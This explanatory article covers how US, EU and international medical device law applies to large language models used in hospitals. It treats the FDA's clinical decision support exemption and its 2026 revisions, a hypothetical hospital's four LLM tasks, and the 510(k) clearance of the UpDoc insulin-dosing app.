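# Medical device regulation and readiness assessment of large language models in hospitals

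## How device law decides what medical software must prove

Medical device regulation sets out what a manufacturer must show before selling a product meant to diagnose, treat, monitor or prevent disease. It covers tongue depressors, pacemakers and some software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does so in the United Kingdom. In the European Union, national authorities and independent assessors share the work under a single regulation.

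Hospitals have recently begun to use large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests in prose. Some staff use them to draft letters, others to suggest diagnoses or help decide which patient a doctor should see first. Most are general-purpose models, built for many tasks rather than one medical use. Device law, by contrast, starts from a product whose maker has written down a specific use. Whether it can govern the use of language models on patients depends on a few legal concepts that predate them.

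### Software as a medical device

Much hospital software, such as payroll systems and appointment calendars, falls outside device law. Regulators in many countries call the software that does concern them "software as a medical device". The term comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines it as software that has one or more medical purposes and achieves them "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software counts as part of a hardware device only if the device needs it to do its medical job, as an infusion pump needs the code that drives it.

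One of the forum's examples is a program that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. The program can run on an ordinary office computer, and the recorder on the patient's chest that collects the data works without the program. The program therefore counts as a device in its own right, and its maker is separately responsible for it.

### Intended purpose and qualification

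The heart program is a medical device because of its intended purpose, not its code. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer declares in the labelling, instructions and promotion. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the main EU law on medical devices, software is a device when the manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The regulation excludes software for general purposes, "even when used in a healthcare setting", so a word processor does not become a medical device when a surgeon types an operation note in it.

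If the maker of the heart program also sells it to amateur runners as a training aid, the EU device rules don't apply to that version because its purpose is lifestyle, even though the calculations are the same. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the 2014 document, likewise treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts of use.

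US law uses the phrase "intended use" and lets the regulator consider more evidence. According to FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for software makers, the phrase refers to the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which the company distributes it can all show that intent, so a disclaimer on the packaging does not necessarily determine the intended use. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* distinguishes intended use from the narrower "indications for use", which name the disease or condition and the patients concerned. The heart program's intended use is to help interpret heart-rate data, and its indications might be suspected arrhythmia in adults.

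A good statement of purpose is quite specific. IMDRF lists what it should contain where relevant:

- the medical purpose
- the disease or condition
- the patients
- the users
- the setting
- the contraindications
- the software's function, including its inputs and outputs and where they enter the clinical workflow

The forum advises against very general or open-ended wording. For the heart program, the statement might read: "Analyses heart-rate recordings from adults with palpitations, for use by cardiologists in outpatient clinics, as an aid to diagnosing arrhythmia; not for patients with pacemakers." A reader can work out from this which patients a study should enrol and what would count as a wrong answer.

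Once the product's purpose is established, the manufacturer or the regulator can decide whether it is a medical device, a step lawyers call qualification. In the United States, this step applies to each function separately, so the FDA may be able to regulate one function of a piece of software but not another. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the example of a tool that only transcribes clinical notes, which would probably fall outside FDA oversight. If the same software also suggested diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions as a device.

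Congress has also excluded several kinds of software from the US definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, healthy living and keeping electronic patient records. It has also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Even when a product meets the definition, the FDA may choose not to apply the requirements because it considers the risk low. This is called enforcement discretion. Sandalow and colleagues give medication reminders as a typical example; the FDA does not expect their makers to apply for review or register the product. In the EU, member states settle borderline cases one by one, though the European Commission can decide for the whole Union.

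### Risk classes and routes to market

A product that qualifies as a device is then classified by risk. Its class determines how much the manufacturer must prove and who checks the proof. The United States has three classes and the EU has four.

| Jurisdiction | Class | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| United States | I (low risk) | Registration and general controls, mostly with no review before sale |
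| United States | II (moderate risk) | 510(k) clearance if a comparable device is already on sale; De Novo classification if there is none |
| United States | III (high risk) | Premarket approval, with clinical evidence |
| European Union | I | The manufacturer declares conformity itself |
| European Union | IIa and IIb | A notified body reviews the quality system and a sample of technical files |
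| European Union | III | A notified body reviews the quality system and the file for each device |

The three US reviews differ considerably in what they require, and premarket approval is the most demanding. For a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the intended use and technology of the two, and Sandalow and colleagues note that this often requires no clinical trial. De Novo classification is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. It creates a device type with its own special controls, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported that about 1,450 AI-enabled devices had marketing authorisation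 as of June 2026, mainly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and most often in class II.

The heart program would probably be in class II too. Its maker would look for a rhythm analyser already on the US market and try to show that the program has the same use and performs comparably. If the maker found none, it would apply for De Novo classification.

In the EU, the same company would probably need a notified body, an independent organisation with authority to assess devices above the lowest class. *SaMD classification*, a guide from Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software to device makers, reports that most medical software falls into class IIa or higher under Rule 11, the EU's classification rule for software. The manufacturer shows that its device meets the law through a procedure called conformity assessment, then puts the CE mark on the product. The United Kingdom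 uses the same four class names and calls its assessing organisations approved bodies.

Device classes with the same numeral are not quite comparable between the US and the EU. Under the US 510(k) programme, the regulator judges a device against another product. In the EU, the manufacturer must meet a list of general safety and performance requirements, whether or not anything similar is on sale. A US clearance and an EU certificate therefore show somewhat different things about the same software.

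After the first sale, a manufacturer must continue to collect evidence about the device in use and act on what it finds, a duty called post-market surveillance. In the EU, every manufacturer needs a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk class and a system for reporting incidents and corrective actions. In the United States, the general controls for all device classes include adverse event reporting, and the FDA can also require performance monitoring for certain devices. The typical worry with AI products is that they gradually lose accuracy as patients or equipment change. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (*JAMA*, 2025) argues for going further, with recurring performance checks after sale in the places where clinicians use the tool.

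### The IMDRF risk matrix

The American and European classes cover every sort of device, from bandages to heart valves, and their traditional criteria are physical, such as how invasive a device is or how much energy it delivers to the body. Software mostly does harm when someone acts on wrong information. The regulators' forum therefore proposed a scheme for software alone in 2014, which categorizes it by how serious the patient's situation is and how much weight the information carries in the decision about care.

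| Role of the information | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Serves to treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

The categories range from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest impact). A situation is critical when an accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious when accuracy is still very important, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but a delay of minutes or hours does not normally change the outcome. Non-serious situations change slowly and need only minor treatment.

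The software's information serves "to treat or diagnose" when someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" management when it helps a clinician towards a diagnosis or guides the next test or treatment. It merely "informs" when it sets out options or gathers data and will not trigger action in the near term.

The heart program helps a clinician reach a diagnosis, so its output drives clinical management. The forum judged the arrhythmia to be serious but not critical and put the program in category II. A small change to the declared purpose could move the program to category III, even if the algorithm stayed the same. This would happen if the maker declared that the program itself diagnoses arrhythmia. It would also happen if the maker sold the program to patients for use without specialist support, because the forum treats a serious situation as critical when lay users are on their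 own.

Two features of the scheme matter a great deal for language models. First, software whose declared purpose spans several conditions gets the highest category that any of them would receive. Second, the matrix doesn't include the likelihood of error. IMDRF acknowledged that patient safety also depends on the maturity of the software's clinical basis, the strength of the evidence and whether a user can spot a wrong answer, but these affect the category only where they bear on the matrix's two dimensions. Two programs with the same declared purpose therefore share a category even if one is wrong ten times as often, and the manufacturer has to address the difference through testing and risk controls.

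The matrix is not law, and the forum wrote that regulators would need to do more work before using it as law. It has still had influence. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that EU guidance explains Rule 11 using the same two factors together, the significance of the information and the patient's condition.

### How language models strain the scheme

The heart program takes one kind of data and returns one kind of result, and its manufacturer can test it on a few thousand recordings similar to those it will process in use. A language model differs in four ways, all of which FDA staff described in a November 2024 discussion paper for an advisory committee, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The paper is not FDA policy.

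A user can type anything into a language model, including a combination of symptoms, test results and history that nobody tried during development. A slight rewording of the request can change the answer. The same model can perform many tasks across many medical specialties. The company that sells a medical product often builds it on someone else's general-purpose model, which the FDA calls a foundation model, and may know little about that model's training data or methods. Under a principle the FDA already had for bought-in software, the device manufacturer gives up control over that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the safety of the device.

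These traits make a product's purpose hard to establish, which is a more basic problem than inaccuracy. One of the FDA's examples is an app in which a user enters a herb and a drug and gets a summary of any interactions in the published literature. The agency regards the conventional version as low risk and exercises enforcement discretion over it. A loosely controlled version with a language model might also recommend a different herb and drug, which would be a new function outside its declared purpose and possibly a device function. Or it might invent an interaction that is not in the literature. FDA staff thought the product might still not meet the definition of a device in that case, although a patient could plainly come to harm. They made a similar point about tools that summarise consultations, where a false sentence can amount to a diagnosis the clinician never made.

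A language-model product may not qualify for the most common US route to market, which requires substantial equivalence to an existing device. FDA staff considered it likely that the new technology would raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, even if the product had the same intended use as a conventional program already on sale. The manufacturer could not then claim substantial equivalence and would need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

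The rules also shape what companies choose to declare. A supplier that announced its model as an aid to diagnosis in any disease would have to defend that claim across all of medicine, and under the forum's principle the model would fall into the risk category of the most dangerous condition it covered. The supplier can avoid this by declaring one narrow medical purpose or, at less cost, none at all. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on sale were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In the same article, a spokesperson for the US health department said that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. That seems to conflict with the clearance of UpDoc, a tool that uses a language model, so the count evidently depends on what the department means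 by a generative device. The FDA was still collecting public comments on how to regulate such products in October 2026.

### Readiness assessment and device assessment

Hospital managers and researchers often ask whether language models are "ready" for clinical use. The word can refer to two different inquiries.

A readiness assessment measures how mature a technology is. The best-known instrument is the scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA developed for space hardware and other fields now also use. It usually has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. In the middle levels, they test a prototype in increasingly realistic conditions, and by level 9 the system has worked successfully in actual operation. The scale helps funders and buyers judge how much development remains, but no level on it gives a manufacturer permission to sell a product.

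A device assessment determines whether one product is safe and effective for the use its manufacturer declares. The European Union regulation defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve the intended purpose stated by the manufacturer, so performance cannot be measured without a declared purpose. The regulation also requires benefit to be weighed against risk for that purpose only.

So a mature model can easily have gone unassessed as a medical device. A supplier may have run its model for years, for millions of users, with good documentation and few breakdowns, and the model would score well on a general readiness scale. But if nobody has declared that it is for detecting sepsis, no manufacturer has had to assemble evidence about sepsis, and no regulator or notified body has examined any. Its record at drafting emails is little help, because the errors that matter in sepsis are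 of a different kind and harm a different person.

A 510(k) clearance may depend on a comparison with an older product and involve no trial in patients, so a cleared device can reach a hospital with little evidence that it improves care there. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of internal checking of AI tools, but that many questions remain about who must make sure a tool keeps working over time. This checking is closer to a readiness assessment than to a device assessment, and hospitals do it whether or not a regulator has made a decision about the tool.

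### One model, four tasks

The running example is an imaginary hospital that licenses one general-purpose language model, which the supplier sells as an assistant for office and professional work of every kind. The hospital's own staff write the instructions that set up the model for each of four tasks.

1. **Drafting discharge letters.** The model turns the ward notes into a letter to the patient's family doctor. A junior doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.
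2. **Summarising records.** Before a clinic appointment the model condenses several hundred pages of a patient's history into one page. The consultant may have ten minutes for the patient and will seldom open the full record.
3. **Listing possible diagnoses.** A doctor enters symptoms, examination findings and test results, and the model returns a list of conditions that could explain them, with the likeliest at the top.
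4. **Ranking emergency patients by urgency.** The model reads the nurses' first notes on everyone in the waiting room and puts the patients in order. Staff normally call them in that order.

The same version of the model performs all four tasks under one contract. A mistake in the letter may reach the family doctor days later, when there is often still time to correct it, but a mistake in the ranking may leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room.

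## The US exemption for clinical decision support

Congress created five exclusions from the US definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. One of them, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers some clinical decision support. It largely determines whether the imaginary hospital could use its language model for the four tasks without any FDA review.

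This exemption is stronger than enforcement discretion, which the FDA can withdraw. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law journal article, describes Congress as "expressly stripping FDA of jurisdiction" over certain medical software. The health secretary can still bring a software function back under device law, but only after taking public comment and finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

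### The four criteria

A function is exempt from device law only if it meets all four of the following criteria. The full wording appears in FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024).

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
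2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

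All four criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do, and none sets a minimum accuracy. FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January, explains how the agency applies them. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may take a different approach that satisfies the statute.

The bar on images and signals excludes the heart program from the previous section, because a heart trace is a pattern. Five successive intervals between heartbeats are also a pattern, even if the software finds them in the patient's record. But if a clinician reads the trace and writes "signs of atrial fibrillation" in the report, those words are medical information, which software may analyse. Similarly, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous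 glucose monitor as a pattern. A language model that only reads text will usually meet this criterion. Many general-purpose models also accept images, but if a doctor asks one to assess a photograph of a rash, the exemption doesn't cover that use.

Under the criterion on medical information, the FDA accepts the kind of information that clinicians use in a patient's care, such as symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries. "Well-understood and accepted sources" must support the information's relevance. The agency's examples of such sources include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks and reference material from government agencies or professional organisations.

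The criterion on recommendations allows software to give a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one, but not a specific output or directive. It also excludes software whose maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the purpose, intended users, intended patients and inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, the data used and the results of clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected. In one example that passes, a tool presents treatments for kidney failure, lists the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates when an expected item is missing from the record.

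### How the guidance changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, and software makers disliked it. According to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), the CDS Coalition petitioned the agency in February 2023 to rescind the guidance, arguing that it departed materially from the draft. The FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its position. On 6 January 2026, it issued a revised version that relaxed several of the positions it had defended, without seeking public comment. Another version, dated 29 January, made only a minor correction.

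The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, which Innolitics transcribed under the misdated title *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment failed the criterion on recommendations. The law firm Covington explained in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that developers seemed to need a list of options for every scenario, even where only one made clinical sense. The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets the criteria. Software may, for instance, suggest one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

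Lawyers have described this change in different ways. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that software with a single recommendation still fails the criterion on recommendations, and that the FDA has merely chosen not to regulate it. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, goes further than the guidance and treats such software as potentially outside the device definition. A hospital that builds its workflow around such a tool depends on a policy that the FDA could withdraw.

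In at least one case the FDA went further. Its 2022 guidance classified software as a device if it identified a specific chemotherapy drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy result. The new version classifies a similar function as a non-device, provided the clinician can review the basis for its output. This function tells the clinician that the patient belongs to the population for which the FDA approved a particular drug.

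The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", which makes the term hard to apply to a language model that suggests diagnoses. One of the agency's examples is software that may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the doctor often wants to find out whether the alternatives are improbable. If a model returns only "pneumonia", the doctor cannot tell from that answer whether it correctly ruled out a blood clot in the lung or overlooked one. The developer could test the model on cases with known diagnoses to measure how often it makes such errors, but under enforcement discretion does not have to submit the results to the FDA.

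### Radiology reports and accepted sources

Another new example, closer to what language models already do, is software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who said the FDA would previously have regulated this function because of the specific recommendation. Lotter thought the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but warned that a model could generate a wrong recommendation that the professional misses.

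The software in this example is a device if it also analyses the image, or if it bases the diagnosis on material that nobody can confirm comes from well-understood and accepted sources. A general-purpose model has learned from a vast mixture of text, and nobody can normally trace one of its answers to particular documents. The FDA has not said whether "sources" means only the documents that a tool looks up and quotes, or also everything the model was trained on. Under the narrower reading, a developer can comply by restricting the tool to current guidelines, but under the broader one, few general-purpose models could qualify for the exemption. Covington noted that the agency also did not address proprietary algorithms or novel data sources.

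The FDA's wording concerns where a tool's information comes from, and a tool could rely entirely on respected guidelines and still apply them badly. Cooley's wording is broader. It lists software that "lacks verification and validation" among the functions that remain devices, which might suggest that exempt software has at least passed some test.

### Risk predictions

In 2022 the FDA said that any risk score or probability for a specific disease was a specific diagnostic output, so software that produced one was a device. The FDA has since deleted that statement. Its 2026 guidance extends enforcement discretion to a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and to one that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

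Small changes can bring these tools back under regulation. The cardiovascular tool becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings is also a device, and the FDA gives no time window for that example. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the boundary lies between 24 hours and the longer term. They thought the FDA had often been too cautious about low-risk software, but questioned whether it was now putting innovation ahead of patient safety, since a poorly validated risk score can hurt patients.

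### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The 2022 guidance also excluded software for time-critical decisions, on the ground that it directs clinicians rather than advising them. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reported the lawyer Brad Thompson's objection that Congress had written no such condition. In 2026 the FDA moved this consideration to the criterion on independent review, reasoning that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. That is easier to connect to the statute's wording, but it changes little in practice. Alarms for sepsis or stroke, which can work from text alone, are still devices. So is software that reads a radiologist's report and admission notes and indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre.

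The agency has never defined "time-critical". Cooley gives 24 hours as an example of the response time that makes software a device. But that figure comes from the guidance's cardiovascular example, where it describes when the patient might have the event, not how fast the clinician must act.

The rule stems from a concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. This bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. In the emergency department, for example, a nurse might leave a grey, sweating patient waiting because the model ranked that patient ninth in priority.

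In 2022 the FDA thought that automation bias was worse when a decision was urgent and when software gave a single answer instead of a list. The 2026 guidance keeps the point about urgency but drops the one about single answers without explaining why. The agency now tolerates software that gives a single answer. If its earlier view was right, it has relaxed the rules for software whose mistakes clinicians are more likely to accept.

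The FDA offers little evidence for either view. Both versions cite one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on decision support in time-critical settings. Cooley fairly objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, but this does not show that doctors are immune to automation bias. The paper is also too old to settle how doctors respond to a language model, which gives its advice in fluent prose with reasons. Those reasons might help a doctor spot an error or make the error more convincing.

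### Whether a written rationale reveals the basis

Suppose a doctor describes a breathless patient to the hospital's model, and it puts a blood clot in the lung at the top of its list of possible diagnoses, with a paragraph of reasons and three citations. This function's exemption depends mainly on whether the reasons and citations let the doctor review the basis of the suggestion.

There is a reasonable case that a model's stated reasons let a doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation, as the exemption requires. A junior doctor judges a consultant's advice by the reasons given, without seeing how the consultant reached it. If the model's reasons include recent surgery and a fast pulse, the doctor can confirm both at the bedside. If they include a guideline that recommends a scan in such patients, the doctor can read it. The doctor can then judge the suggestion on its merits,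 however the model arrived at it. The 2026 changes support this argument. Developers may now summarise the "general approach" behind a recommendation at a level of detail that suits the user, and the FDA wants them to avoid information overload. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) concluded that developers may have more ways to satisfy the criterion.

The opposing argument is that a language model's explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what led to the answer. The model produces the explanation as it produces any other text, one piece at a time, according to what is likely to come next, and nothing in that process guarantees faithfulness. The answer may have depended on the patient's age or a stray phrase in the nurse's note, while the explanation gives a textbook justification that mentions neither. Citations have a similar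 weakness, since a real paper may not support the sentence beside it, and a doctor who only glances at the title won't notice. The doctor also can't easily tell from the explanation that the model ignored an important blood result.

Two of the FDA's examples favour this stricter view. One is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It does not qualify for the exemption because the clinician cannot tell which information from the record it considers, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The other tool ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It does not qualify because the clinician gets neither the full study reports nor an indication of which studies best match the patient. A general-purpose model that reads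 a whole medical record has much the same problems as the mammogram tool. A hospital that builds on another company's model may not have the details of the training data that it would need to disclose.

The disagreement is about the word "basis", which could mean either the justification for a recommendation or its cause. The statute is consistent with both meanings. The FDA's kidney example suggests the first, since the clinician can compare the patient with a named guideline. Its objection in the mammogram example, that the clinician cannot see the key variables, concerns the second. A tool that retrieves a passage from a current guideline, quotes it and shows the patient's details beside it has a good chance of meeting the criterion. A general-purpose model that generates an answer from its training and then an explanation is much harder to fit within the FDA's examples.

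Testing could narrow the dispute. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to see whether they meet the criterion. A useful test of a language model would give clinicians realistic cases, include some wrong answers supported by plausible rationales, and count how many of those errors the clinicians caught in the time they normally have. The guidance does not require such a test or set a pass mark for one.

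The FDA also has not explained how the criterion applies to language models. Covington calls the guidance silent on AI, though it mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of methods that a developer might summarise. The use of machine learning therefore does not in itself disqualify a product. Hospitals and doctors doubt that they should have to evaluate these products themselves. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for such devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The exemption assumes that the clinician can act as a safeguard, although checking one recommendation is easier than evaluating a whole product.

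### The four tasks under the criteria

The same model can be exempt for one task and a device for another. The table applies only if someone has declared a medical purpose for each task. A supplier that makes no medical claim raises a separate problem.

| Task | No images or signals | Medical information | Recommendations to a professional | Reviewable basis | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
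| Drafting discharge letters | Yes, if text only | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not a device |
| Summarising records | Yes, if text only | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not a device |
| Listing possible diagnoses | Yes, if text only | Depends on sources | Yes, for a list | Uncertain | Unclear |
| Ranking emergency patients | Yes, if text only | Probably | Probably not | No | Device |

Discharge letters are the easiest case. The FDA gives discharge papers as an example of a permitted summary, and the junior doctor who corrects the draft can compare it with the ward notes. The four criteria may not matter, because according to Covington the agency has previously indicated that some software for clinical documentation counts as administrative support. The exemption is less certain if the model adds a conclusion that no doctor has reached, such as "likely heart failure, consider a diuretic", because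 that is a recommendation about diagnosis and treatment.

The separate exclusion for patient records does not cover the record summary, because it applies to software that stores or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, not software that analyses the chart for diagnosis or treatment. The summary can probably qualify as decision support, since the FDA accepts summaries and the full record is available for checking. The rule on time-critical decisions probably does not apply, because a routine appointment is not an emergency. However, the consultant has only ten minutes and seldom opens the full record. Linking each sentence to the original entry would help the consultant check what the summary includes, but would not reveal an allergy that the model left out.

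The list of possible diagnoses may or may not qualify for the exemption. The FDA explicitly accepts this kind of output when it is based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and a professional finalises it. The hospital would still have to show that the doctor can review the basis for the list and that the model draws on accepted sources.

The emergency ranking is almost certainly a device. Staff normally follow the order, so it directs their decisions, and they have little time to question it. The FDA has no example of software that ranks a whole waiting room, but the sepsis alarm and the stroke transfer tool are similar. It would be hard for a supplier to defend classifying the ranking as hospital administration, a category that includes admissions and appointment schedules, because the order depends on a judgement about how ill each patient is.

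If the first three tasks are exempt, the FDA will not review evidence about them before use, and device makers' duties after sale will not apply. The Cures Act still requires a public report every two years on the benefits and risks of excluded software. For the 2024 edition, the FDA examined published studies, adverse event reports, expert interviews and public comments, mostly from July 2022 to July 2024, and found more benefits than risks overall. That finding covers all five kinds of excluded software, so it provides little evidence about any one model. These sources may also miss harm from a line left out of a summary, because the clinician may not know that the line was missing.

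### Wellness products, clinical evaluation and software for patients

On the day it issued the January guidance, the FDA also loosened its policy on general wellness products. Some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin may now avoid device regulation if their makers intend them solely for wellness and make no disease claims. The change affects consumer products more than the hospital's four tasks.

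A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reported. The statutory requirements for devices remained, but developers lost one of the FDA's own documents on how to evaluate such software. The decision support guidance of 29 January still lists a document with the same title among relevant policies, now with a link to the international regulators' forum.

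Neither January change extended the decision-support exemption to software for patients. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may exercise enforcement discretion under other policies. Covington noted that earlier drafts of the guidance had proposed such discretion for some patient-facing decision support, but the 2026 version did not restore it or address health chatbots. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper seeking comments on generative AI devices more broadly. For now, if the hospital offered its list of possible diagnoses to patients through an app, it could not rely on the exemption, even if the app clearly explained the basis for the list.

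## UpDoc: a language-model tool cleared for one narrow use

The exemption for clinical decision support does not cover software that advises patients. UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, therefore needed the FDA's permission before sale. It appears to be the only product with a language model that has received that permission. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the Californian company UpDoc, Inc. applied on 29 September 2025 and received clearance on 23 December under the number K253281.

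The FDA's public documents on the December 2025 clearance do not mention artificial intelligence. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced in a press release that it had clearance for the first software as a medical device "that uses patient-facing large language models". The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in an analysis published the same day, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), could not rule out that UpDoc meant a newer clearance. The law firms Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, and McGuireWoods both connect the announcement to the December decision.

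### The cleared use

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives the intended use as medication management for adults with type 2 diabetes. The app provides "insulin treatment plan instructions" based on a plan that a healthcare provider has specified. It is available only on prescription, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

In its press release, UpDoc calls its product "physician-grade agentic AI" and lists tasks such as adjusting medications, facilitating laboratory orders and coordinating with care teams, but the clearance covers only the insulin instructions. A hospital that wanted the other functions would have to find out whether each one was a device function and, if so, whether the FDA had reviewed it.

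### From conversation to dose

UpDoc consists of a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application with two components, the Conversation Service (or "UpDoc Agent") and the Clinical Service. According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm handles the dose. Innolitics infers much the same design from patents. Most of the detail here comes from the company's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter. For an imaginary patient who takes 20 units of long-acting insulin each night, the process would run roughly as follows.

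1. The clinician enters the treatment plan in the portal: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rules for adjusting the dose, and what to do about low or high readings and related symptoms.
2. The patient reports to the app by keypad, chat or voice, for example: "It was one-sixty when I got up, and I took my twenty last night." A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly.
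3. The language model turns the sentence into data: a fasting glucose of 160 mg/dL and a dose of 20 units taken.
4. The Clinical Service compares the patient's readings with the target, which might be 80 to 130 mg/dL, and applies the clinician's rules. The default limit on any one adjustment is 20 per cent, so the next dose would be between 16 and 24 units unless the clinician had set a different limit.
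5. The app gives the patient the new dose. It can also tell the patient to eat something sweet, check their blood sugar, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

The calculation is deterministic, so the same data and plan always produce the same dose. The dose can rise every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

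The app handles symptoms under a separate rule. It records whether a symptom is present but does not interpret it or diagnose its cause. If the clinician's plan covers the symptom, the app follows the plan, which may change the dose or lock the app. Otherwise, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The public documents do not describe how the agent responds to a remark that is neither data nor a symptom, such as a question about stopping a statin.

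This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose. The main risk, as Innolitics points out, is that the model passes the wrong facts to the calculator. If the patient says "sixty" and the model records 160, the calculator would receive a high reading and might raise the dose, when a reading of 60 is dangerously low and the patient needs sugar at once. The 20 per cent limit would restrict the increase, but the patient still would not be told to eat. A connected meter would prevent this error for glucose readings but not for symptoms. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit wobbly since lunch", the lock works only if the model recognises that as a symptom.

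### How UpDoc was equivalent to an older device

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin app, which the FDA cleared in February 2019. NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from the body that evaluates treatments for England's health service, describes an app that can adjust doses weekly without a professional's approval. The FDA had therefore already cleared an app that changed insulin doses automatically. The summary from UpDoc's maker shows how the two products differ.

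| Feature | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad or linked meter | Keypad, chat, voice or linked device |
| Symptoms | Not among the inputs | Recorded; can change the dose or lock the app |
| Insulin products supported | 11 | 14 |
| Limit on one dose change | 20 per cent, or just under 30 per cent for increases in some plans | 20 per cent by default; the clinician can change it |
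| How often the dose can rise | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days |
| Advice besides the dose | None listed | Eat something sweet, check blood sugar, contact the clinician, seek medical attention |

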